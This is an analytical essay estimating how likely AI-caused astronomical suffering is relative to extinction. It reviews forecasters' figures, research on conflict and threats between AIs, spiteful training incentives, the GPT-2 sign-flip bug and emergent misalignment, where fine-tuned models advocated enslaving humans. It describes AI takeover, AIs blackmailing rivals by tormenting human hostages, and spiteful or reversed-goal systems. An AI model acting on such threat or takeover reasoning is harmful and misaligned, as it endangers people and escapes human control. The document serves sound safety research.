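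An AI that cared slightly about its workers would reduce their suffering only if kinder designs took few extra resources. Gloor considers an AI that values happiness and also cooperates with people who want to reduce suffering. He suggests it might avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause by giving up perhaps no more than 15% of the happy minds it could create. The billionth or trillionth of an AI's resources that Greenblatt considers enough to spare humanity is far too little to cover a 15% loss across a whole civilisation. The same AI might therefore spare humanity and still use workers that suffer.

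### Drescher's estimate

Drescher gave her numbers in a footnote to *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post asking why so few people in AI safety give priority to s-risks. She put the chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several AI systems become extremely capable at around the same time, at about 90%. She then guessed that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as multipolar takeoffs. (She also calls them "only a bit less likely", which doesn't fit, since 1–10% as likely means ten to a hundred times less likely.)

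| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a multipolar takeoff | 90% | 90% |
| S-risk, relative to multipolar takeoff | 1% | 10% |
| Product | 0.9% | 9% |
| Drescher's overall range | 0.1% | 10% |

The top of her overall range is close to the product, but the bottom is nine times lower. A bottom of 0.1% would require either a multipolar takeoff chance of about 10% or s-risks only about 0.1% as likely as such takeoffs. She doesn't explain the wider range, but presumably she doubted her inputs. In a separate answer to her own question, she used one tenth, the top of the 1–10% range, and called it a "wild guess".

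The estimate covers the period until shortly after superintelligence arrives. Drescher wrote it after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Her main evidence for the 90% was that progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been quite slow, and slow progress gives rivals time to catch up. She noted that progress could speed up at any moment.

She also wrote that extinction is "arguably" somewhat more likely than an s-risk. This fits the top of her range better than the bottom. A 15% chance of extinction is about 1.7 times a 9% chance of an s-risk (a ratio of s-risk to extinction of 0.6), but 150 times a 0.1% chance. She mentions having heard the objection that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction, but she doesn't say who made it or what condition it assumed. She replied that a factor of ten would not change her priorities.

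Her figures do not assume an AI takeover, so they would include a war between AIs still obeying rival governments. If every s-risk they cover involved a takeover, and takeover had a 35% chance (Shlegeris's figure for the next ten years), the chance of an s-risk given takeover would be between 0.009 / 0.35 = 2.6% and 0.09 / 0.35 = 26%. Dividing by Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover would give a ratio of s-risk to extinction between about one tenth and about one. This calculation combines three people's guesses about different periods. Because it also assigns every s-risk to takeover, it is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

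### From conflict to suffering

Drescher argues that once there are several AIs, one failure to coordinate could start a war, and that one uncooperative system might be enough even if it had only 1% of the others' power. She is less worried about a takeoff with one dominant AI, because a conflict needs at least two sides and humans would be a weak opponent. Nearly all of her estimated probability of suffering outcomes therefore depends on conflict, and she says little about simulations or workers.

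But a war between AIs is not in itself an s-risk. One reader pointed out that nobody can blackmail a paperclip maximiser by threatening to simulate torture, since it cares only about paperclips. The reader suggested that Drescher might have expected AIs that were almost, but not fully, aligned. Drescher agreed and added that GPT-4 already sounded "pretty aligned" to her, maybe dangerously so.

Her 1–10% therefore has to cover several steps after a multipolar takeoff: a serious conflict occurs, at least one powerful party minds suffering, another threatens to create it, that party carries out the threat, and the scale is astronomical. For the total probability to be 10%, the five steps would need an average probability of about 63% each, given the earlier ones (0.63^5 ≈ 0.10). A total of 1% would require about 40% each. Neither average is absurd, but 63% is high for steps such as carrying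 out a threat that has already failed to achieve its purpose. War could also cause suffering without any threats, for instance if it reached worlds full of sentient beings, so threats don't have to account for the whole 1–10%.

Threats against living people have similar requirements. A commenter on the LessWrong post about suffering among people now alive suggested that misaligned AIs might torment humans to blackmail an aligned AI, and thought this would become likely in a world with 10 to 100 AIs. The post's author had doubts, because somebody would first have to solve alignment, a second AI would have to appear before the first gained complete control, and that second AI would have to prefer blackmail to its other options. If the hostages were simulated, the second AI would also have to convince the aligned AI that they were conscious.

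These requirements make threats less likely after a complete takeover than during a struggle for power. Once misaligned AIs hold all the power, no human government or aligned AI is left to blackmail. The remaining targets would be aliens and any misaligned AIs that cared about people or about suffering. Greenblatt expects that many AIs would care about humans a little. That concern could save people's lives, but it would also give other AIs a reason to use them as hostages. Greenblatt thinks a threat carried out against humans would probably lead to something worse than death.

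### Would capable AIs fight?

The main objection to Drescher's estimate is that war wastes resources. Two AIs could divide whatever they would fight over, and both would end up with more than if they had fought. Drescher herself argued that if researchers found a way to prevent such conflicts, every reasonably rational AI would adopt it voluntarily to keep the gains from trade. A reader replied that the AIs should then be able to find the solution themselves. If so, conflict would be easy to prevent, and the AIs would probably prevent it without researchers' help.

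Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) gives the Center on Long-Term Risk's answer to this objection. He calls a conflict "costly" if there was another outcome that every party would have preferred, and asks how agents that maximise their expected gains could end up in one. His list of explanations builds on a 1995 paper about war by the political scientist James Fearon.

Private information is one cause. Suppose AI A and AI B are competing for resources worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 10. A doesn't know whether B is weak, in which case A would win with 80% probability, or strong, in which case A would win with only 40%. A weak B expects 20 − 10 = 10 units from fighting, and a strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50. A now has two sensible offers:

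- Offer B 50 units. B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 50.
- Offer B 10 units. A weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 40 − 10 = 30 on average.

If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 units. That is more than 50, so A makes the low offer and accepts a 50% chance of war. If B turns out to be strong, the war leaves A with 30 units and B with 50 on average. A split of 40 and 60 would have been better for both, but A could not have known that B was strong.

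B could avoid the war by proving its strength, but it might also have to reveal a weakness. Clifton suggests that AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report only what a deal requires. Humans can't do this, which is one of the better reasons to expect AIs to fight less than people do.

Another cause is the inability to make binding promises. If A expects B to become much stronger soon, A may attack now, because B can't guarantee that it won't exploit its future power. AIs might solve this too, by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

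Clifton gives three reasons why such solutions might fail. An AI that stops to redesign itself to be more transparent could fall behind its rivals. AIs might become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or build reliable successors. And very complex civilisations might be too hard to verify at any level of technology. The first two reasons apply mostly to the early stages of a multipolar takeoff, the period Drescher's estimate covers. If that period is short, the AIs have less time to fight but also less time to learn how to avoid fighting.

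Better promises would not prevent every conflict either, and the ability to make binding promises can itself cause one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) has an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Both do so before either can verify what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. An AI could promise to lower its demand if the other had made an incompatible one, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

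These arguments answer the claim that rational AIs would never fight, but they don't show how often such AIs would fight. Clifton gives no probability of conflict. He says that cases in which one side loses nothing by fighting, such as pure spite, seem "quite unlikely" at first sight, so most of the conflict he has in mind would be instrumental. His essay belongs to a series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), which explicitly assumes rather than argues that the expected losses from conflict are large enough to be worth studying.

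### The Center's work in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2025 describes two main lines of research. One studies how language models acquire malicious personas, which belongs to the value-driven route, and the other tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. The review gives no probability for either route. The Center's division of effort doesn't show which route it considers more likely, because that division also depends on where a small team can make progress.

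The conflict research concentrates on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree to simulate a war if their negotiations fail, and to accept its result instead of fighting a real one. An AI could also adopt a "surrogate goal" of preventing some harmless event, such as a rival simulating clouds, and care about this slightly more than about what it really wants to protect. A rival would then do better to threaten the harmless event, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

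If AIs used these methods reliably, threats would contribute very little to s-risk. DiGiovanni thinks AIs will likely use them by default, but calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". AIs or their developers might rule the methods out by accident. As a precaution, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The AIs might also start fighting before they had made any such agreement. DiGiovanni also says that, in the Center's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about these methods, even with a lot of explanation.

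The agenda gives no number for conflict or for threats that AIs carry out, but it suggests how much using these methods by default could matter. If Drescher's 0.9–9% consisted entirely of suffering from such threats, and she made no allowance for methods of this kind, then AIs using them successfully in 80% of the relevant conflicts would reduce her range to 0.18–1.8%. Successful use in 95% would reduce it to 0.045–0.45%. "Likely" but "not overwhelmingly likely" could describe either 80% or 95%.

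## How much comes from what an AI wants?

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI with almost the right values may cause more suffering than one whose values are completely wrong. A paperclip maximiser would create minds only if they helped it make paperclips. A nearly aligned AI might want to fill galaxies with minds for their own sake, so a small mistake about what makes a life good could ruin an astronomical number of lives. Tomasik gives no probability for this, and very few published estimates cover suffering that results from an AI's values.

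### Near misses

Tomasik assumes that human values are a very small part of the range of goals an AI could have, so an AI with an arbitrary goal would rarely care about anything people sympathise with. Alignment research moves an AI's goals towards human values, but he also assumes that some goals that narrowly miss those values would lead an AI to create vast numbers of creatures resembling humans or animals without ensuring that they live well.

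In Tomasik's more realistic example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries to obey, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than if an AI aimed to cause suffering, but he still considers the outcome terrifying.

He also gives an example from ordinary life. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked a colleague whether an email telling Podesta to change his password was genuine. The colleague meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. Either a correct answer or complete gibberish would have prevented this.

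Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and raises the most somewhere in between. The risk is roughly zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and zero with perfect alignment. He doesn't say where the risk peaks, or on which side of the peak current research lies.

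If he is right, the ratio of torment to extinction could rise as alignment improves, even as both become less likely. In an invented example, a takeover by an AI with unrelated goals has a 50% chance of causing extinction and a 0.5% chance of causing a torment-level outcome, while a near miss has a 20% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing a torment-level outcome.

| | Little progress on alignment | More progress |
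|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 40% | 8% |
| Near misses as a share of takeovers | 5% | 40% |
| Extinction, given takeover | 48.5% | 38% |
| Torment, given takeover | 0.98% | 4.3% |
| Ratio of torment to extinction | about 1/50 | about 1/9 |
| Extinction through takeover, overall | 19.4% | 3.0% |
| Torment through takeover, overall | 0.39% | 0.34% |

Alignment research cuts the overall chance of extinction by more than five sixths in this example but barely changes the chance of torment. If the chance of takeover had fallen only to 20%, the overall chance of torment would have more than doubled, to 0.86%. The effect on the absolute risk of torment therefore depends on whether takeovers become rarer faster than near misses grow as a share of them.

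Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI that roughly understood human values might avoid the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating animals being eaten alive if it learned something useful from it. Many near misses might also give the AI a distorted idea of sentience, so that it created far fewer sentient minds than an aligned AI would, and perhaps less suffering. He thinks a few kinds of near miss could be devastating enough to matter even at a low probability, but says he doesn't know enough to have firm opinions.

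The argument also has limited use as advice. If safety researchers stopped work, AI companies would still try to make their systems follow human wishes, so the likely result would be careless alignment. That could produce more near misses, because fewer people would be looking for errors.

Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while an AI that reversed the concern would produce the maximum. If the chance of a reversal were above one in a million, the attempt would do more harm than good on average. That figure is a break-even point that follows entirely from the amount of suffering he assumed, not an estimate of how likely a reversal is. He calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether the conclusion is right.

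### Sign flips

In Tomasik's toy example of a sign flip, a cosmic ray changes the AI's goal from V to −V, where V measures how well the world satisfies human values. This kind of near miss is worse when the developers have described human values more accurately, because the AI can then work against them more thoroughly. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. Tomasik finds human sign errors slightly more worrying, though separate teams could check each other's work.

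Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, seems to have given the only numerical estimate for this event. The LessWrong post about suffering among people now alive cites it second-hand as 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. It comes from his comment on *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a 2020 discussion of whether a programming error could cause an outcome worse than extinction. Another participant had argued that developers would notice a reversed AI and turn it off long before it could stop them. Kokotajlo replied that this lowered his estimate by about a factor of ten. He had no definite number before then, but thought he would probably have said 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten.

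Kokotajlo was estimating the chance of a worse-than-death catastrophe caused by a sign error that nobody catches in time. He gave no deadline and didn't assume a takeover. Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's figures together imply an 8.75% chance of extinction through takeover. Kokotajlo's central figure would make the sign-error catastrophe about 1/2,600 as likely as that extinction, and the ends of his range would make it about 1/26,000 and 1/260 as likely. This comparison combines guesses that three people made years apart about different periods, and it covers only one of the ways an AI's goals could lead to torment.

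Kokotajlo's main evidence was that a sign flip had already happened at a major AI company. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes using human ratings to train a language model with 774 million parameters. Training maximised a reward r, learned from the ratings, minus a penalty k for drifting from natural language. A change to the code reversed the sign of the whole expression. On its own, this would have given −r + k, which rewards drift and would usually produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still applied and training in effect maximised −r − k. The model still wrote fluent English, but it was trained to produce text that people would rate as badly as possible.

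The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent. They were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished. They later suggested letting any rater stop the process, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

The bug shows that a sign error can survive in working code and produce a competent system that does the opposite of what its developers wanted. It is much weaker evidence about AI takeover. The text the raters judged worst was pornography, which is very far from the worst possible world, and the model could not resist correction. A similar error could cause astronomical suffering only if the AI had a detailed and accurate idea of human values and enough power to act against them, and its developers noticed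 nothing until it was too late. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that the probability of this was close to zero, because everything about the system except one sign would have to be nearly perfect. The participant made an exception for AIs modeled on humans, such as uploaded brains that had evolved through harsh selection, because human minds are already capable of torture.

The participant who had persuaded Kokotajlo was much more sceptical than he was. They estimated a less than one in a million chance that a blank-slate AI trained on the reverse of its intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. In their experience, such systems usually fail to learn. Their main reason for not going lower was that they distrusted extremely small probabilities. The estimate is for death, and torment would presumably be even less likely.

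However, GPT-2 had already learned English before it was trained on the reversed reward, and developers of current models likewise apply rewards to systems that have learned a great deal from human text. The sceptic thought a sign error was possible in an AI that already knew a lot and took a newly inserted goal literally, but seriously doubted that anyone would build one that way. Current training falls somewhere between that design and training from a blank slate, so the figure of less than one in a million doesn't settle the question.

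Errors could also occur after training, when fewer people might be watching. The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a programmer who reverses the meaning of a setting in a database without updating all the software that reads it. A system that keeps learning from that database would start making whatever it was meant to improve as bad as possible. Gwern argued that careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks all fail sometimes, and that disasters happen when they fail together. Still, a complete reversal should be among the easier errors to spot, because the system starts doing the opposite of its job.

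Some safeguards would limit the damage from a reversed goal even if nobody noticed the error. Yudkowsky's proposal amounts to giving the AI a goal U = V + W, where V is the intended goal and W is a strong aversion to something trivial. If an error reversed U, the AI would mainly try to produce the trivial thing, which people would much prefer to torment. But if the error reversed only V, the AI would maximise −V + W and the safeguard would fail. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested choosing two excellent outcomes and giving one a value of 1, the other −1, and everything else 0. Under certain assumptions, both maximising and minimising this goal would lead to a good future. Neither idea fits easily with current AI systems, whose developers don't write their goals as equations.

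### Christiano's hundredfold guess

In a forum discussion about whether to work on s-risks or existential risks, Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable. He thought most of the suggested scenarios were unlikely to lead to "optimized suffering", meaning suffering that somebody deliberately makes as severe as possible, and said that only conflict and unknown causes really made sense to him. His figure therefore covers both threats and cruelty for its own sake, and it isn't conditional on AI takeover.

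Converting Christiano's estimate into a ratio to extinction requires an assumption about what he was comparing s-risks with. If he meant existential risk from AI takeover, and all s-risk came through takeover, the chance of an s-risk given takeover would be 1%. Using Greenblatt's 25% for extinction, the ratio would be 1/25. Using Christiano's own later figure of 50% for the death of most humans, it would be 1/50, although the death of most humans isn't quite extinction.

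Another forum user later summarised Christiano's view, from memory, as roughly a 1% chance that someone intentionally creates a non-trivial amount of suffering. This figure and the one hundredth may both be accurate, but neither confirms the other, because 1% is a probability while one hundredth is a ratio between two probabilities. A non-trivial amount of suffering could also be far less than an s-risk.

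### Spite

An AI could also want to harm others because its training rewarded something close to harming them. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines an agent as spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. This includes a general desire to harm, hostility towards a particular group and a desire for revenge, but not punishing others purely to deter them.

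Competition is the simplest way they think spite could develop. If developers keep whichever of several AIs scores highest, an AI with 5 points could give up 1 point to lower a rival's score from 6 to 3. It would win by 4 to 3, despite scoring worse than before. Repeated selection like this favours AIs that like to see their rivals lose. Selecting AIs by their absolute scores would remove the advantage, since the AI would only have lost a point.

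Spite can also work as a commitment. If others believe that an AI will retaliate even when doing so badly harms itself, they are more likely to give in to its demands, so training among many agents could favour an AI that truly enjoys retaliation. A third source of spite is human behaviour, since an AI that learns from people who take revenge when they gain nothing by it may copy the motive along with the act.

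Macé and colleagues add that a mild tendency towards punishment could become extreme outside training. An agent with a "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until someone betrays it, then punishes them forever. If the threat works, nobody betrays the agent during training, so it never carries out the punishment and training never corrects the severity. The AI could then seem peaceful after training but still be disposed to punish without limit.

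Humans are a partial precedent. Few people want to harm others unconditionally, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal. Vengefulness probably evolved as a deterrent, yet a 2019 review that Macé and colleagues cite found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Some belief systems have even condemned sinners to eternal torment.

Spite would also make the conflicts in Clifton's work more likely. In the earlier example, AI A must choose between a safe offer of 50 units and a low offer of 10, which a weak B would accept and a strong B would answer with war. Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B is weak, and suppose A loses s units of satisfaction for every unit B ends up with. A spiteful A compares:

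- the safe offer: 50 − 50s
- the low offer: q(90 − 10s) + (1 − q)(30 − 50s)

The low offer is better whenever q is above 1 / (3 + 2s). Without spite, A risks war only if it thinks the chance that B is weak is above one third. If s is 0.5, this threshold falls to one quarter. An AI's desire to harm its rival can therefore increase the risk of suffering that arises as a means to an end, which makes it harder to divide the total between the instrumental and value-driven routes.

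A spiteful AI could frustrate people by killing them, since most people strongly want to live. Greenblatt's estimates of 8% for many deaths from active motives and 4% for extinction would include such killings. A spiteful AI would produce a torment-level future only if it preferred that people keep suffering rather than die, or if it kept creating new victims.

It is also unclear whether spite that appeared during training would last. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. In the first, an AI acquires a mixture of rough motives, some of which later develop into a stable goal, and spite would matter only if it were among those. In the second, an AI's early history makes little difference, and its final goal depends on what the training objective rewards and which solutions neural networks tend to find. They call it "very unclear" how an AI's goals would relate to the features of training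 that developers can change, and they give no probability for a spiteful AI.

Greenblatt argues that an AI would probably drop such specific concerns on reflection, which makes spite towards humans seem less likely to last. The AI might come to see a dislike of its former trainers as arbitrary. It would also have defeated its rivals by then, so spite that had served as a commitment would have lost its original purpose.

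This argument is reasonable for grudges against particular people but weaker for spite in general. Reflection might turn a desire to punish certain humans into a desire to punish everyone who breaks some rule, which could affect far more minds. Philosophers and theologians have thought about retribution for centuries, and many still endorse it. An AI could also endorse it after reflection, particularly if it had learned to reason about justice from their books.

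### Hostile aims after narrow training

In people, sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together. Language models show a roughly similar pattern, in which teaching them one kind of bad behaviour can bring out others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. It sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was about 6%.

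In a comparison set of training examples, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples learned to write the same flawed code without becoming hostile. So the code alone wasn't enough to cause the hostility, and the assistant's apparent bad faith seems to have mattered. In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, the same researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for the worst-affected models.

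These experiments are further evidence against using a complexity prior to dismiss hostile goals. Training a model on a few thousand examples on an unrelated subject can be enough to make it act like the villains in the human writing it was trained on. This fits Levin's view that AIs that defy people often adopt a malicious persona.

These results provide much less evidence about torment after a takeover. The percentages measure how often researchers classed answers to certain questions as misaligned, not the chance that an AI has a lasting goal. An AI could also want to enslave or kill humans without wanting them to suffer. A model that plays a villain in one short conversation might abandon the role in the next. To torment humans after a takeover, it would have to keep the same aim through years of planning and probably through the design of its successors.

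These experiments do not appear to have changed any published estimate of suffering outcomes. Greenblatt's later increase concerned industrial expansion, and Levin gave no probability for an AI that keeps people alive to hurt them. The Center on Long-Term Risk began studying malicious personas but did not quantify the danger. Kokotajlo's estimate predates the results by about five years and concerns a bug, so it does not cover an AI that acquired cruel aims through ordinary training.

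### Humans who want others to suffer

People could also use an obedient AI to make others suffer. Gloor's 2016 paper includes the case of an AI built by people who want to punish an outgroup, such as religious fundamentalists who want to punish sinners. Neither this case nor that of a sadistic ruler with an obedient AI would count as an AI takeover. Better alignment makes this danger worse in one respect, because a cruel ruler needs an AI that reliably obeys.

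In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a series of informal posts, Althaus estimates the probability of a similar outcome. He thinks it very unlikely that a totalitarian regime will control most of humanity's future. But he gives a probability of "perhaps even more than 1%" that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial fraction of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. In a pilot survey, he found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This suggests that retributive ideas appeal to some people, though agreeing with a survey question is very different from acting on it.

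Althaus's 1% is 300 times Kokotajlo's central figure for a sign flip. It should not be divided by the 8.75% chance of extinction through takeover, which would give a ratio of about 1/9, because the 1% is for a future under human rule and takeover ends human rule.

Several broader judgements combine suffering caused by AI with suffering caused by humans. 80,000 Hours includes permanent dictatorships in its guess about outcomes worse than extinction. DiGiovanni compares deliberate harm by future actors with the systematic cruelty of past dictators, and his category of intentional s-risks would include harm by either a sadistic human or a spiteful AI. Christiano has said he doesn't think misaligned AI accounts for most s-risk, so his hundredfold guess may also include much suffering under human control.

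Tomasik suspects that humans are less likely than a near-miss AI to produce the very worst futures, because human brains are similar and ordinary instincts mean that few people want to maximize suffering. The main exception he gives is religious belief in eternal punishment, which has led many people to see endless torture as just.

An AI can also cause great suffering while doing what people want, without malice or a takeover. Gloor mentions the possibility that people build an AI that ignores the suffering of strange or voiceless minds, such as worker programs and simulated animals. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) warn that aligning powerful AI with current values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

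## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments add, and how reliable are the numbers?

Nearly all the suffering estimates so far come from individuals who were already interested in the subject. Surveys and tournaments gather answers from many more people, including sceptics, but seldom include questions about suffering. The largest survey of AI researchers puts extinction and every other terrible outcome into one category, and the questions in the best-known tournament on these risks were about deaths. A study with only 22 participants came closer to separating suffering from extinction, because it included questions about both extinction and very low well-being.

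### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results for 2022 and 2023, when 738 and 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The best was "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

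In 2023, 2,704 people answered this question. They gave the worst category a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least a 10% chance. In 2022, the median was also 5%, but the mean was 14%.

A respondent who expected AI to keep people alive in agony would presumably have put that future in the worst category. The 5% therefore includes any outcomes of this kind that respondents had in mind, but we can't tell what share of the 5% those outcomes make up. Extinction was the only example given, which probably made people think of it first.

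Each respondent also answered one of three more specific questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These answers are close to those for the worst category, so Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or disempowerment.

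This is weak evidence for a low ratio of suffering to extinction. A world of captive, suffering humans would count as severe disempowerment, so the specific questions don't exclude it. The answers are also too coarse to reveal a small probability of torment. If torment were one hundredth as likely as extinction, someone who gave extinction 5% would have to add 0.05 percentage points for torment, and hardly anyone answers a survey that precisely.

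In another part of the 2023 survey, 1,345 people rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved. None was specifically about severe suffering. The closest was authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which 73% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it would be disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers don't distinguish between the two. A similar question about s-risks would have the same problem, since people could be very concerned about an outcome they thought almost impossible.

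### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Participants forecast a range of risks, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Many were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Grace and colleagues give the median forecasts for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals:

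| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| 15 general existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

There were 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risks in total. The intervals show how much each median might have changed with a different sample of similar people, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

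The tournament also covered a wider category of AI catastrophe, again defined by deaths, to which superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts 12%. None of these figures is conditional on a takeover, so none can be the denominator for a suffering estimate that is. Even for an unconditional suffering estimate, the ratio would depend heavily on which group's forecast was used. If torment by 2100 had a hypothetical 0.1% chance, it would be about a quarter as likely as extinction using the superforecasters' median, but one thirtieth as likely using the AI experts'.

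### Low well-being as a separate outcome

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were concerned about it. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

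"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction or a collapse that kept either the world's population below a million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived in agony under a productive AI economy would not have counted.

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider range of outcomes by 2100. In two of them, powerful AI is in use, at least half the population of 2023 is still alive, and median human well-being has dropped below 4 out of 10.

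| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because humans misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI, without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

When both kinds of human misuse are excluded, the concerned group considered very low well-being about one fifteenth as likely as extinction (1 / 15), while the sceptics considered it about 80 times as likely (2.5 / 0.03). Nearly all of this difference comes from their estimates of extinction, since their estimates of very low well-being are much closer. Many sceptics thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, so they would expect most AI disasters to leave survivors.

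These ratios are for a far milder outcome than torment. The scale comes from the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. The researchers used the score of the middle-ranked country, which was Bolivia at 5.684 for 2020–2022. Several countries already scored below 4, and few people would say their inhabitants would be better off extinct. The question leaves out digital minds, and it could miss human suffering if an AI altered people to report being happy. Because it doesn't assume a takeover, it would also include social harms from AI systems that people still controlled.

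These ratios add medians, which is also risky because the person who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to another. The sceptics' median chances of at least one serious outcome were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% from 2200 to 3023, which add up to 39.6%. But their median chance of avoiding all such outcomes for 1,000 years was 70%, which leaves only 30%. With ten or eleven answers per group, a ratio between two medians can be quite misleading.

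Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise that the two groups roughly agree about the risk over 1,000 years, which the concerned put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. These totals combine extinction, the death of half the population and very low well-being, so they are even less useful for estimating suffering than the separate answers.

### A database without suffering

Aird (2020) compiled a public database of existential risk estimates from books, papers, interviews and surveys, with separate sheets for conditional and unconditional figures. In the version of 20 May 2020, neither sheet has an entry for suffering outcomes. The database includes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a reply by James Fodor that put the risk at 0.05%. Estimates of existential catastrophe could include torment-level futures, since the term need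 not mean extinction, but they do not give such futures a separate probability.

The database also has a question from Metaculus, a forecasting website, on whether there will be "zero living humans on planet earth on January 1, 2100". In July 2019 the median answer was 1% and the mean was 8%. Forecasts on this question can be scored only if the answer is no, because a yes would leave nobody to score them. Forecasts about astronomical suffering would be even harder to score, because survivors might be unable to tell whether simulated minds in another galaxy were in pain.

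### No record to check

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, which can't happen with forecasts about what follows an AI takeover. In one six-year competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. In the 2022 tournament, answers couldn't be checked against outcomes as late as 2100, so for distant questions people were rewarded partly for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought about other people's reasoning, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong.

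Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred.

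People who underestimated the speed of AI progress probably also underestimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. This affects the probability of suffering relative to extinction much less, because that depends on what a powerful AI would do with people and other minds. A forecaster can be wrong by ten years about AI progress in mathematics and still be right about what such an AI would do.

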